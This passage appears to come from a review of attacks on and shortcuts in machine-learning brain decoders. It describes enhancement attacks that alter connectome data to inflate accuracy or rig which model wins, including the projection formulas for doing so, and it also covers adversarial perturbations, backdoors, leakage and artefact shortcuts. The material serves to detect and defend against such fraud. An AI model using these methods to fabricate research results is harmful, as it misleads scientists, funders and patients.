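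Rosenblatt and colleagues then took the role of a researcher who receives the altered dataset without knowing its history. They trained new models and tested them on held-out people in the usual way. On the original data, accuracy was about 50%, barely above the 48% from always answering "no diagnosis". On the altered data, it was 99% for all three types of model: two linear classifiers (a support vector machine and logistic regression) and a small neural network.

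The original and altered data again correlated at 0.99, but this permits larger changes than one might expect. If the added pattern is unrelated to the original values, its standard deviation can be about a seventh of theirs. A change of that size is hard to notice in any one entry, but thousands of coordinated changes can easily separate the groups.

Data altered with any one of the three models also raised the accuracy of the other two, because the gradients of different models tend to point in similar directions. A dishonest researcher therefore wouldn't need to know which model other people would use to check the result.

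The attack also worked on a second dataset, of 1,126 young people, where it raised the models' accuracy at predicting sex from 76–79% to almost 100%. BrainNetCNN, a deeper network designed for connectomes, was somewhat harder to enhance on the diagnosis task, but its accuracy still rose from 41% to 79%.

### Making one method win

A researcher with a new method may care less about high accuracy than about beating existing methods. Transfer makes this harder, because an ordinary enhancement also raises the accuracy of the rival methods.

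Rosenblatt and colleagues reduced this problem by training both models and comparing their gradients. Let g₁ be the gradient for the model that should win and g₂ the gradient for the model that should lose. They removed from g₁ the part that points along g₂:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

A small step along what remains lowers the first model's loss and, to a first approximation, leaves the second model's loss unchanged. But the second model can learn a new boundary when someone retrains it on the altered data. They therefore added an optional term that actively works against it:

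x′ = x − λ(g₁′ − ηg₂′)

Here g₂′ is the part of g₂ that does not point along g₁, and η controls how strongly the alteration suppresses the second model.

In the best case, the neural network beat both linear models by 17 percentage points, although the methods had performed equally well on the original data. The altered data still had a correlation of 0.99 with the original data. In one test without the optional term, the network reached 77% and both linear models reached 62%, even though the alteration had targeted only logistic regression.

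Altering a dataset could also determine which of two neural networks was more accurate. One alteration gave BrainNetCNN 85% accuracy and the simpler network 52%. Another favored the simpler network, which reached 99% while BrainNetCNN reached 80%. A company could use such a dataset to convince investors that its model beats the industry standard.

### Noise that lowers accuracy

Rosenblatt, Rodriguez and colleagues also added small amounts of noise designed to make connectome models fail. The attacker needed to know the model's parameters. Wu and colleagues report that such changes can cut classification accuracy to 0%.

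The altered connectomes again correlated with the originals at 0.99. A high correlation between two versions of a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform the same on both.

### Shared data and code

Sharing data and code, which many scientists treat as the main protection against unreliable results, can fail to expose an enhancement attack. Sharing works well against mistakes in the analysis, because another researcher can read the code, run it and see where the numbers came from. But an enhancement attack alters the data, so the code can have nothing wrong with it. Anyone who downloads the altered connectomes and runs the code on them will also get 99% accuracy, which appears to confirm the result.

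The original connectomes would expose the change, but the dishonest researcher doesn't release them. Raw scans would help, because anyone could reprocess them and compare the results with the published tables. Wu and colleagues argue that only an open examination of the raw data and processing code can confirm an enhancement attack. However, a dishonest researcher could alter the raw scans too. Rosenblatt and colleagues altered only processed connectomes, and they suggest that changes made earlier in the pipeline might be less effective because later processing could weaken them.

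### Accidental data leakage

Data leakage can also make accuracy falsely high, even when nobody has altered the data. It occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training, usually through a mistake in the analysis. Unlike with deliberate enhancement, the fault is often in the code, so sharing the code can reveal it.

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) cite one review that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields and another that found possible leakage in 10 of 57 brain-imaging prediction studies. To measure its effect, they introduced five kinds of leakage into analyses of four large datasets. The models predicted age, attention problems and performance on a matrix reasoning test.

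The table gives results from one dataset of several hundred young people. Performance is the correlation between the predicted and true values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Analysis | Attention problems | Matrix reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Change when choosing features with the test data included | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
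| Change when 20% of the people appear twice | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Change when correcting for background variables with the test data included | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The correct analysis could not predict attention problems, but one mistake produced a correlation of 0.48, which would look like a respectable finding. The mistake was to use everyone's data, including the test participants', when choosing the 5% of connections most related to the attention score. Among so many connections, some match the scores by chance, and when the test participants' data influences the choice, those chance matches hold in the test too. The same mistake did little to improve predictions of age, which the scans really did predict well.

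Duplicates inflate results because the model has already trained on data from some of the people in the test set. Repeated scans can have a similar effect if a researcher treats them as scans of different people. *Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results* reports that, in data from 1,529 people, the connectome most similar to a given scan came from the same person 62.5% of the time. A model can therefore partly recognise the person rather than learn anything general about age or diagnosis.

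Other kinds of leakage had little effect. Putting members of the same family in both the training and test sets barely changed the correlations in the full datasets, and raised them by only 0.02 to 0.04 in a sample made up entirely of twins. The effect of leakage varied more in small samples. When Rosenblatt and colleagues reduced a dataset to 100 people, family leakage changed the correlation for matrix reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13.

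Leaks are accidental, so some of them lower performance, as the last row of the table shows. An enhancement attack is designed to raise performance, and the attacker can increase the step size until the result is good enough.

### Provenance tracking and replication

Provenance tracking records where data came from and every later change to it. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention DataLad, a system that manages data and code together. A complete record would show that someone had changed the connectomes after processing. But if someone alters the data before the record begins, the altered files are entered as the originals, and the record would not show the change.

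Cryptographic signatures have the same weakness. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, recommend that devices accept only firmware signed by a verified party. A signature on a dataset could likewise prove that nobody had changed the data since signing, but not that the data were genuine when signed. To protect against a dishonest researcher, the record would have to start at the scanner and be controlled by someone else.

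Replication in independent data avoids this problem. The pattern that produces 99% accuracy exists only in the altered files, so it will be missing from scans that another group collects. Laboratories that analyse the same altered download, however, may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

A failed replication doesn't prove fraud, because honest results often weaken in new data. Wu and colleagues describe two studies in which accuracy was lower in the new sample, which had about 1,000 people. Such a drop could come from differences in scanners, processing or participants, or from leakage in the original analysis. But a fall from 99% to roughly chance would be hard to explain innocently and should prompt a request for the raw scans.

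Wu and colleagues knew of no real cases of enhancement or adversarial attacks in this field. This is only mildly reassuring, because they also note that there are few replication studies that might detect one.

Replication is much less useful against a backdoor. EEG decoders with backdoors were about as accurate on clean trials as those without, so they would probably also do well on new recordings that lack the trigger. A record of where each training trial came from would be more useful, because it could lead investigators to whoever supplied the altered trials.

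## Why small changes can move a decoder's decision

Backdoors and enhancement attacks work because someone has altered the data. A perturbation added to a single recording is harder to explain because it can fool a decoder trained on unaltered data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), a study of how networks pack many features into few units, describes the cause as an open question. Most of the proposed explanations come from image recognition, and some fit brain recordings better than others.

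### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest explanation. A linear decoder with two classes chooses between them by the sign of its score w·x, the weighted sum of the entries in the trial x. A perturbation δ shifts this score by w·δ. If no entry can change by more than ε, the largest possible shift is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The attacker achieves it by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative.

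Suppose a trial has 22 channels and 1,000 samples, or 22,000 entries, and every weight is 0.01 in size. If each entry changes by ε = 0.005 in the direction of its weight's sign, it shifts the decoder's score by only 0.00005, but all the entries together shift it by 1.1. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √22,000 × 0.00005, or about 0.007. The aligned change has about 148 (√22,000) times the effect of a random change of the same size.

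This fits Zhang and Wu's finding that random changes did little harm, while aligned changes of the same size pushed accuracy below chance. It also helps explain universal perturbations, because the best direction for a linear decoder depends on its weights and not on the trial, so one fixed pattern can push every trial toward the same class.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a trial with more entries usually has a larger score too, so the shift need not grow relative to the score. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier stayed just as visible. They also built a task with no adversarial examples. The right half of each image was black in one class and white in the other, so changing the classifier's answer meant turning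 that half grey.

The number of entries therefore matters only relative to how much information each one carries. If imagining a movement shifts every entry by an amount d, an attacker has to shift every entry by about d to cancel it. In the black-and-white images, d is huge, but in EEG it is far smaller than the background activity. A decoder can still detect the movement by adding up small shifts across thousands of entries, so an attacker can change the decision by making similarly small changes to those entries.

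### Where the linear picture fails

Many deep networks are made of linear pieces, with a new piece starting wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses from one piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradients along it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. These results conflict with a literal reading of the linear explanation, which would put both ends of the line on the same piece.

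EEGNet seems closer to linear at small budgets. In Rehman and Shafique's tests, the gap between the many-step PGD attack and one-step FGSM grew with the budget but stayed below one percentage point. PGD would have done much better if the starting gradient were a poor guide. This evidence is indirect, because a stronger attack might exist that neither method finds. Zhang and colleagues also assumed a flat decision boundary when they built their P300 wave, and were surprised that it worked even though their decoder included nonlinear steps.

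### Weak signals and few trials

The activity that an EEG decoder detects is weak compared with the background. This well-established fact explains why averaging ten responses made EEGNet so much more accurate. It is less certain that the weak signal makes decoders vulnerable.

A weak signal could make a decoder easier to fool because it leaves a small decision margin, the gap between the score of the true class and the highest score of any other class. In the linear example, suppose the background in each of the 22,000 entries varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of about 1.48. If the decoder is right 75% of the time, its average score is only about 1.0 on the correct side of zero, and the aligned shift of 1.1 lowers its accuracy to 47%. If it is right 99% of the time, its average score is about 3.45, and the same shift lowers its accuracy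 only to 94%.

The example also suggests why averaging failed as a defence. Averaging ten trials shrinks the background by a factor of √10 but does not shrink the response or a perturbation added afterwards. With ε = 0.01, the 75% decoder would be right on 21% of single trials under attack but on fewer than 1% of averages, because less noise remains to push an input back across the boundary by chance. EEGNet showed a similar pattern, with a balanced accuracy of 24% when Zhang and Wu attacked single responses and 3% when they attacked averages. The match is only rough because real background activity is not independent from entry to entry.

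Few studies have measured margins directly. Bindra compared each trial's margin with an upper limit on how far a perturbation could move EEGNet's scores, and could not guarantee that even one trial was safe at any perturbation size above zero. But the limit was very loose, so the margins may not have been small.

Zhang and Wu's two-class attack pushed each trial away from the decoder's own answer, so a successful attack turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right. If it succeeded on every trial, the accuracies before and after would add up to 100%. On error feedback from people the decoders had not been trained on, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN each went from 64% to 36%. EEGNet went from 63% to 38% on flashed images. Nearly every trial was evidently close enough to the boundary for a change of 0.1 per entry to flip the decoder's answer.

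A model trained on few labelled trials can easily learn accidental patterns, which might also make decoders fragile, but the evidence for this is weak. In the same experiments, EEGNet trained on about 200 trials from one person in the error-feedback task and about 17,000 trials pooled across people in the flashed-image task. The attack flipped nearly every decision in both. More data might still help against smaller perturbations, but this is hard to judge from an attack that almost always succeeds.

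Networks trained on tens of thousands of clear images of digits are also vulnerable to small changes, so neither weak signals nor scarce data can be the basic cause. Both may still make the problem worse for brain decoders.

### Boundaries close to the data

A decoder can also become sensitive to small changes by learning to cancel noise. Suppose one channel records a response of size 0.1 on top of background activity of size 1, and a second channel records almost the same background without the response. Subtracting the second channel from the first removes nearly all the background and leaves the response, so a good decoder gives the second channel a large negative weight. But an attacker can then cancel the response in that difference by lowering the first channel by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05, and each change is a twentieth of the size of the background.

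*Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, which measured blood oxygen with infrared light, warns that channels can receive large weights for this reason. *Integrating across neuroimaging modalities boosts prediction accuracy of cognitive ability* gives a similar warning about brain scans. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* measured the effect in fMRI and found that voxels with more strongly correlated noise got higher weights. The relationship was consistent across 17 people but very weak, with an average correlation of 0.045. None of these experiments involved an attack, so the link to adversarial vulnerability is an inference.

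Tanay and Griffin describe a more general version of the problem. If real data hardly vary in some direction, the decision boundary can tilt along that direction until it lies very close to the data, with almost no effect on accuracy. In one of their calculations, a drastic tilt changed the classification of only 0.2% of the data. Some tilting is useful, as in the two-channel example. But if training doesn't discourage large weights enough, the boundary can tilt further to fit chance patterns in the training data, which makes the classifier more vulnerable without making it more accurate.

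Filtered EEG hardly varies along many directions in the input space. A recording with 250 samples a second can contain frequencies up to 125 cycles per second, but a typical filter keeps only those between 4 and 38. Training on filtered data does little to make the decoder ignore the nearly empty frequencies, so an attacker who alters the signal after filtering can use them. On flashed images, the perturbations for ShallowCNN were spread widely across frequencies, which fits this explanation, but those for EEGNet lay mostly inside the band the filter kept, so EEGNet's vulnerability on this task must have had another source.

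### Features that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the problem comes from "non-robust features" in the data. These are patterns that predict an image's label well, but people cannot interpret them and small changes to the image can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy does not prevent it from relying on them.

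In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to different classes, then relabelled them with those classes. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images could classify ordinary images well, so the perturbations must have contained information that helps predict an image's class.

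Researchers disagree about what adversarial perturbations exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in their own right. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some perturbations exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than any feature of the data.

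Geirhos and colleagues found a related weakness, called texture bias, in 2018. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape, while standard image networks mostly named the texture. A network can therefore be accurate on ordinary photographs without using the features people consider important.

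It's unclear how far these ideas apply to brain decoders. Nobody appears to have repeated the relabelling experiment with brain recordings. The enhancement attacks by Rosenblatt and colleagues came close, because new models learned from the pattern added to the connectomes. But the test data also contained the pattern, so the results don't show that the pattern predicts anything in real scans. EEG has no obvious equivalent of texture, though fMRI maps contain fine patterns that could play a similar role.

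EEG spellers use the P300 and the response to flicker, which are real and well-understood brain responses, but a faint imitation of either can fool a speller. This is one reason the idea that fragile features are the ones people can't interpret fits EEG poorly. Another is that people can't identify an imagined movement from an EEG trace anyway.

In EEG, fragile features may often be weak ones. Elimadi built an artificial dataset with 30 strong features and 70 that were 30 times weaker. A small network trained on perturbed inputs kept the strong features and dropped all 70 weak ones. If a brain decoder behaved the same way, it might lose much of the signal it needs, but this is conjecture because Elimadi's network reconstructed its inputs rather than classifying them.

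### Why perturbations transfer

For linear decoders, transfer depends on the angle between their weights. If an attacker moves a trial a distance ε along the first decoder's weights w, the second decoder's score changes by

ε‖w′‖ cos θ,

where w′ is the second decoder's weights and θ is the angle between w and w′. The cosine is 1 if the weights point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. With 22,000 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.007 in size. A cosine of just 0.1 therefore makes a transferred perturbation about 15 times as effective as random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why they often make the same mistake under attack.

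Rehman and Shafique tested the role of the angle by compressing two EEG networks, either storing the numbers with only 8 bits of precision or removing the smallest half of the weights. They then compared the gradients of the original and compressed networks. Transfer efficiency is the accuracy loss from a transferred perturbation divided by the accuracy loss from one made directly on the target.

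| Network and compression | Cosine between gradients | Transfer efficiency, original to compressed | Transfer efficiency, compressed to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 8-bit | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| EEGNet, half the weights removed | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| ShallowCNN, 8-bit | 0.996 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| ShallowCNN, half the weights removed | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.904 |

Transfer was weaker where the gradients were less alike. Within a single compression method, however, transfer was not consistently better for people whose decoders had more similar gradients. Rehman and Shafique therefore treat the result as a clue to the mechanism, not proof of it.

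Zhang and Wu mention an objection to explaining transfer by similarity. Perturbations often transfer better in one direction than the other, even though similarity is the same in both. In their imagined-movement tests, perturbations generated from EEGNet hardly affected DeepCNN, but those generated from DeepCNN lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 67% to 48%. The formula allows for this because the size of the target's weights and the shift needed to cross its boundary can differ between models, while the cosine is the same both ways.

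Perturbations can also transfer from networks to classical decoders. Zhang and Wu tested this on a classical P300 decoder that reached 89% balanced accuracy on averaged responses. Perturbations made with the three networks lowered its accuracy to between 55% and 70%. Random noise alone lowered it to 78%, so part of the loss did not depend on the attack.

### Deep and classical decoders

Classical decoders are vulnerable too, so depth is not the cause. The spellers that Zhang and colleagues attacked used classical statistical models, and Bindra found that two classical imagined-movement decoders lost about as much accuracy as EEGNet. Image classifiers show the same pattern. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on handwritten digits, a classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of them and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

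They argued that depth could help a network resist small changes. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't be flat around each training example and still separate the classes. A deep network can be flat near the examples and steep between them. Ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage this, because it rewards correct answers only on the examples themselves.

The design of the network affects how large a change the attacker needs. In Rehman and Shafique's tests, ShallowCNN was about as accurate as EEGNet on clean trials, but the same PGD attack reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 23% and ShallowCNN's to 42%. When Zhang and Wu allowed changes that were nominally ten times larger, both networks fell below chance. Surplus parameters don't seem to cause the vulnerability, since removing half of EEGNet's weights left its accuracy under attack at 24%.

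Depth may still add a separate weakness. A hidden layer can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, so an attacker can make small changes to many unrelated features that together shift the one that determines the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that this might be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not required. The classical decoders support this second claim, because they are vulnerable despite having no hidden layers. No one appears to have published a test for superposition in an EEG decoder.

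Superposition could also explain why attacks on deep networks are hard to interpret. Tanay and Griffin noticed that perturbations against a linear digit classifier looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while those against a deep image network looked like meaningless noise. The attack on the flicker speller was interpretable, but a perturbation made for a deep decoder might be less recognisable, even when magnified.

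## Features decoders exploit when nobody is attacking

A decoder can learn to rely on a shortcut feature even when nobody has altered its data. Such a feature predicts the label in a dataset without reflecting the brain process of interest. For example, if people clench their jaws slightly whenever they imagine moving their right hand, a network can score well by detecting jaw muscle activity.

A shortcut is already in the recordings and the decoder learns it during training, whereas an attacker adds an adversarial perturbation later, usually after computing it from a trained decoder. If a shortcut is faint, an attacker could add a weak copy of it to a recording and change the decoder's output without anyone noticing. A backdoor works in much the same way, except that the attacker also puts the shortcut in the training data.

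A decoder that relies on a shortcut can still be accurate on held-out trials, because those trials often come from the same people, sessions and equipment as the training trials.

### Muscle and eye activity

A blink often produces a swing of 100 to 200 microvolts, according to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), and muscle activity ranges in frequency from about 20 to more than 300 cycles per second. The brain rhythms that accompany movement and speech are much weaker. In *How large an effect would we have seen?*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 microvolts for these rhythms in one dataset.

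Nobody can check what a person imagined saying, so researchers who decode imagined speech often test their methods on spoken words first. Adeika and Osuagwu examined whether spoken words are a good test of these methods. They trained EEGNet on recordings from ten people to identify which of four Spanish words a person was saying, and varied the set of electrodes it used.

| Electrodes | Accuracy (chance is 25%) |
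|---|---|
| All 128 on the scalp | 42% |
| 40 over the brain's movement areas | 35% |
| 2 on the earlobes | 48% |
| 4 around the eyes | 62% |
| 2 over the lips | 74% |

Speech should change the brain's rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second, but decoding from that range was only 26% to 27% accurate. Most of the scalp electrodes' accuracy therefore probably came from signals produced by the face. Discarding the trials with the largest artefacts hardly changed the accuracy.

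EEGNet could also miss the intended brain signal. Adeika and Osuagwu weakened the 8–30 Hz rhythm in real recordings of imagined speech, using a different pattern for each word. Even with the largest change, EEGNet reached only 29% accuracy when trained on one person at a time. A simple classifier that used the strength of each rhythm reached 98%. A method that does well on spoken words can therefore still fail to detect this kind of signal in imagined speech.

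The evidence of muscle activity in imagined speech is less direct. In a dataset with five imagined phrases, accuracy was 26% using signals at 8 to 13 cycles per second and 38% using signals at 62 to 100 cycles per second, where muscle activity usually dominates. The dataset has no muscle recordings that could confirm that muscle activity caused the higher accuracy.

Decoders can exploit even a tiny trace of an artefact. Another speech dataset has 68 channels, six of which record signals from sources such as the eyes, heart and muscles. A common preparation step subtracts the average of all the channels from each one. If a researcher then drops those six, every remaining channel still contains each of them at 1/68 of its original strength. One set of features distinguished imagined speech from rest 70% of the time with these traces present, but only 50% of the time after Adeika and Osuagwu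 removed them. An attacker might be able to imitate a trace this faint, though nobody appears to have published an attempt.

Eye movements can be just as misleading. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, re-examined a study that had decoded handwritten characters with 94% accuracy. The participants wrote "HELLO, WORLD!" in fixed boxes while looking at the tablet, so the direction of their gaze indicated the character. Ravishankar and colleagues reached 85.6% accuracy using only one signal component that captured horizontal eye movement. When they trained a decoder on the L's in "HELLO" and tested it on the L in "WORLD", it did no better than chance, although the hand movement was the same.

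In a follow-up experiment, four people kept their eyes on a screen while writing one of four letters on a tablet. EEGNet identified 41% of the letters, compared with 25% by chance. When the participants only imagined writing, it identified 29%. The task differs from the earlier one, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much less information remains when the eyes stay still.

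### When muscle activity is useful

If muscle tension reliably accompanies an intended movement, whether a decoder is wrong to use it depends on its purpose.

Relying on muscle tension is an error in a scientific study of the brain. Signals from two lip electrodes can identify a spoken word, but they aren't evidence of how the brain represents speech. Timing can sometimes separate brain activity from artefacts. *Decoding Saccadic Eye Movements from Brain Signals Using an Endovascular Neural Interface* (2025) describes a decoder that detects eye movements using electrodes inside a large vein over the brain. The signal began to change before the eyes moved, so that early change couldn't be an artefact of the movement. Timing is less helpful for ruling out muscle artefacts, because muscles become active slightly before any visible movement.

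A device is useful only if its user can produce the signal it detects. Someone who can still blink or tense a muscle may benefit from a device that detects it, and *EEG Blink Artifacts Can Identify Read Music in Listening and Imagery* (2025) suggests using blinks when good EEG isn't available. But a decoder that relies on lip movements will fail for someone who can't move their lips. Adeika and Osuagwu point out that tests on healthy speakers can't reveal this failure. For a person with ALS, such a decoder might work at first and then fail as the paralysis progresses. If a user can reliably control a muscle, an electrode placed over it may work better than a full EEG cap, as it did with the spoken words.

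A diagnostic cue can come from outside the brain. Tremor in a person with Parkinson's disease could add muscle activity to the EEG, and the tremor would be a real sign of the disease. But a decoder that relied on it might miss patients without tremor and tell doctors little they couldn't already see. Muscle activity would be worthless as a cue if the patients were tense only because the researchers had recorded them in a hospital and the healthy volunteers somewhere more relaxing.

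### The timing of blocks

EEG changes gradually during a session, so a decoder can often estimate when a trial was recorded. If all the trials of one class come from the same part of the session, the decoder can use recording time as a shortcut to identify that class.

In the dataset with the four Spanish words, every session began with spoken words, continued with imagined speech and ended with trials in which people visualised the word's meaning. Adeika and Osuagwu's decoder distinguished imagined speech from visualisation 86% of the time, but a rule that used only the trial's position in the session was right every time. They then compared only trials close to the boundary between the two conditions. To check the effect of the break alone, they also compared trials on either side of a break within the same condition, which the decoder told apart up to 63% of the time. After they corrected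 for this effect, the difference between imagined speech and visualisation remained in only one of four versions of the test.

A larger dispute concerns EEG recorded while people looked at pictures of 40 kinds of object. The original 2017 study reported 93.9% accuracy, but it showed each kind of object in its own block and took training and test trials from the same blocks. As *Decoding Brain Signals from Rapid-Event EEG for Visual Analysis Using Deep Learning* recounts, critics recorded new data with the same design and reached 100% with a very simple classifier. They argued that the classifiers were detecting the block rather than the object.

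*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends the original design. After filtering to remove slow drift, accuracy on the original data was about 50%, far above the 2.5% expected by chance. The same methods performed at or near chance on recordings of a blank screen between blocks, which should also contain drift. This is good evidence that drift doesn't explain all of the decoding accuracy. But the lower accuracy after filtering suggests that the original figure depended heavily on signals unrelated to the pictures.

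*NeuroStream* (2026) reports that accuracy is close to chance when the pictures appear in random order. It suggests that blocks may also give better results because people know what kind of picture is coming, and their expectation produces brain activity that isn't a response to seeing the object. Random order has drawbacks too, since the response to one picture can overlap with the response to the next and the task demands more attention.

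### The participant's identity

A network can recognise people from their EEG, much as it can from repeated fMRI scans. If a researcher cuts each recording into short segments and divides the segments randomly between training and testing, the network can diagnose a test segment by recognising whose it is. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) examines this form of data leakage, often called identity confounding, in digital health data.

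Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, tested the same classifier on two datasets. One has 121 children, about half of them with ADHD, and the other has 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease. When Aggul split the EEG segments at random, so that the same person could appear in both the training and test data, balanced accuracy was 95.6% for ADHD and 92.0% for Parkinson's. It fell to 61.0% and 56.2%, where chance is 50%, when Aggul tested the classifier only on people it had not trained on. Identity may not account for the whole drop, because each two-second segment shared half its data with the next, so some test segments in the random split partly duplicated training segments.

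*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 63 studies that used deep networks to identify disorders and found that most had data from the same people in both the training and test sets.

Decoders can keep some accuracy when no participant appears in both the training and test data. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) reports 72.7% accuracy for a compact network on 121 children, and EEGNet did about as well in Aggul's ADHD tests. Aggul's results are uncertain even with 15,000 segments, because each child counts as only one independent example.

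### An audit of identity in foundation models

Public encoders like those that Cong and colleagues exploited are EEG foundation models, whose pretraining usually needs no labels. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) examined three of them, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. Their pretraining data ranged from about 2,500 hours of EEG for LaBraM to 60,000 for REVE.

Lin and colleagues passed recordings from four groups of people through each of three models and trained simple classifiers on the summaries the models produced, one to identify the person and another to predict the condition or diagnosis in people it had not trained on. They then removed every direction in the summaries that a linear classifier could use to tell people apart, and tested the prediction again. The table gives the range across the three models.

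| Task | People | Correct person | Correct condition, new people | Change after removing identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or mental arithmetic | 36 | 70.5–99.5% | 71–76% | +6 to +12 points |
| Rested or sleep-deprived | 36 | 73–97% | 54–56% | +1 to +7 points |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 65 | 91–99% | 75–81% | Not measurable |
| High or low stress | 17 | 59–98% | 44–50% | Not measurable |

The stress data gives the clearest example of misleading accuracy. An earlier study reported about 90% accuracy with the same people in the training and test sets, but this was the best of four random splits, and the worst gave 67%. When Lin and colleagues tested the three models on new people, none did better than chance. Mixing participants and choosing the best split could therefore account for all of the earlier study's above-chance accuracy.

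On the mental arithmetic task, by contrast, removing identity information improved accuracy, from 75.5% to 87.5% for LaBraM. Identity had been obscuring the useful signal rather than supplying a shortcut. A model can therefore contain much information about identity without relying on it for a particular task.

Fine-tuning the models for each task increased the share of variation due to the person's identity in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The share due to the condition rose consistently only for mental arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, the two tasks for which earlier research had established an EEG marker.

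The way a person's EEG weakens as frequency rises helps identify them. Removing this background slope reduced LaBraM's and CBraMod's ability to identify people by 9 to 19 points but hardly affected REVE's. Some of REVE's information about identity also survived the linear removal, since a more flexible classifier could still identify the right person 56% of the time in the sleep data.

Removing identity can't show whether the Alzheimer's result is genuine. Each person has only one diagnosis, so removing what distinguishes the people also removes what distinguishes the diagnoses. The models may have detected the disease or some other trait that was more common among the patients. Age is an obvious candidate in Alzheimer's studies. In a different Alzheimer's dataset that Brookshire and colleagues used, the patients averaged 74 years old and the comparison group 64. A network that had learned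 to estimate age could do well on new people from that clinic.

### Dataset identity and negative controls

Recordings also differ between hospitals because their equipment, data preparation and patients differ. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested whether five foundation models (the three that Lin and colleagues examined, plus BIOT and EEGMamba) retain these differences.

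Zare measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier using any of the five models could tell a Western dementia dataset from a Korean one with an AUROC of 1.000. When Zare shuffled the dataset labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. Filtering and rescaling the recordings lowered REVE's AUROC only to 0.999, so the difference wasn't just electrical hum or signal strength.

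If a developer pooled these datasets and most of the dementia patients came from one of them, a model could get a high score by recognising the dataset. Zare's main clinical tests avoided this by training and testing within a single dataset, so dataset identity can't have inflated their results. The protocol used four negative controls to look for other explanations of apparent skill:

1. Compare the model with classifiers that use hand-designed features, such as the strength of each rhythm.
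2. Replace the pretrained weights with random ones.
3. Shuffle the diagnoses and retrain the final classifier.
4. Adapt the model using scrambled diagnoses, to see whether correct ones matter.

The table shows AUROC for the first two controls on four tasks. The Korean task has three classes, so its score is an average.

| Task and model | Pretrained | Random weights | Best hand-designed features |
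|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure, 23 children (REVE) | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy (BIOT) | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (REVE) | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia, Korean hospital (REVE) | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.736 |

For Alzheimer's disease, pretraining barely improved BIOT's score. For seizures, the random network achieved about two-thirds of REVE's improvement over chance. On the Korean data, all five pretrained models did worse than the hand-designed features. These comparisons measure how much of the performance depends on pretraining, but the part that doesn't may still come from real signs of disease.

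REVE did better than the alternatives on seizures and on telling the two dementias apart, but both comparisons with hand-designed features were uncertain enough that it may have had no advantage over them. Shuffling the diagnoses lowered the seizure score to about 0.5, so that result depended on the correct labels. In the adaptation test, correct and shuffled diagnoses led to nearly identical scores on a two-class version of the Korean task, though the training schedules also differed. No model showed an advantage that met all of Zare's conditions.

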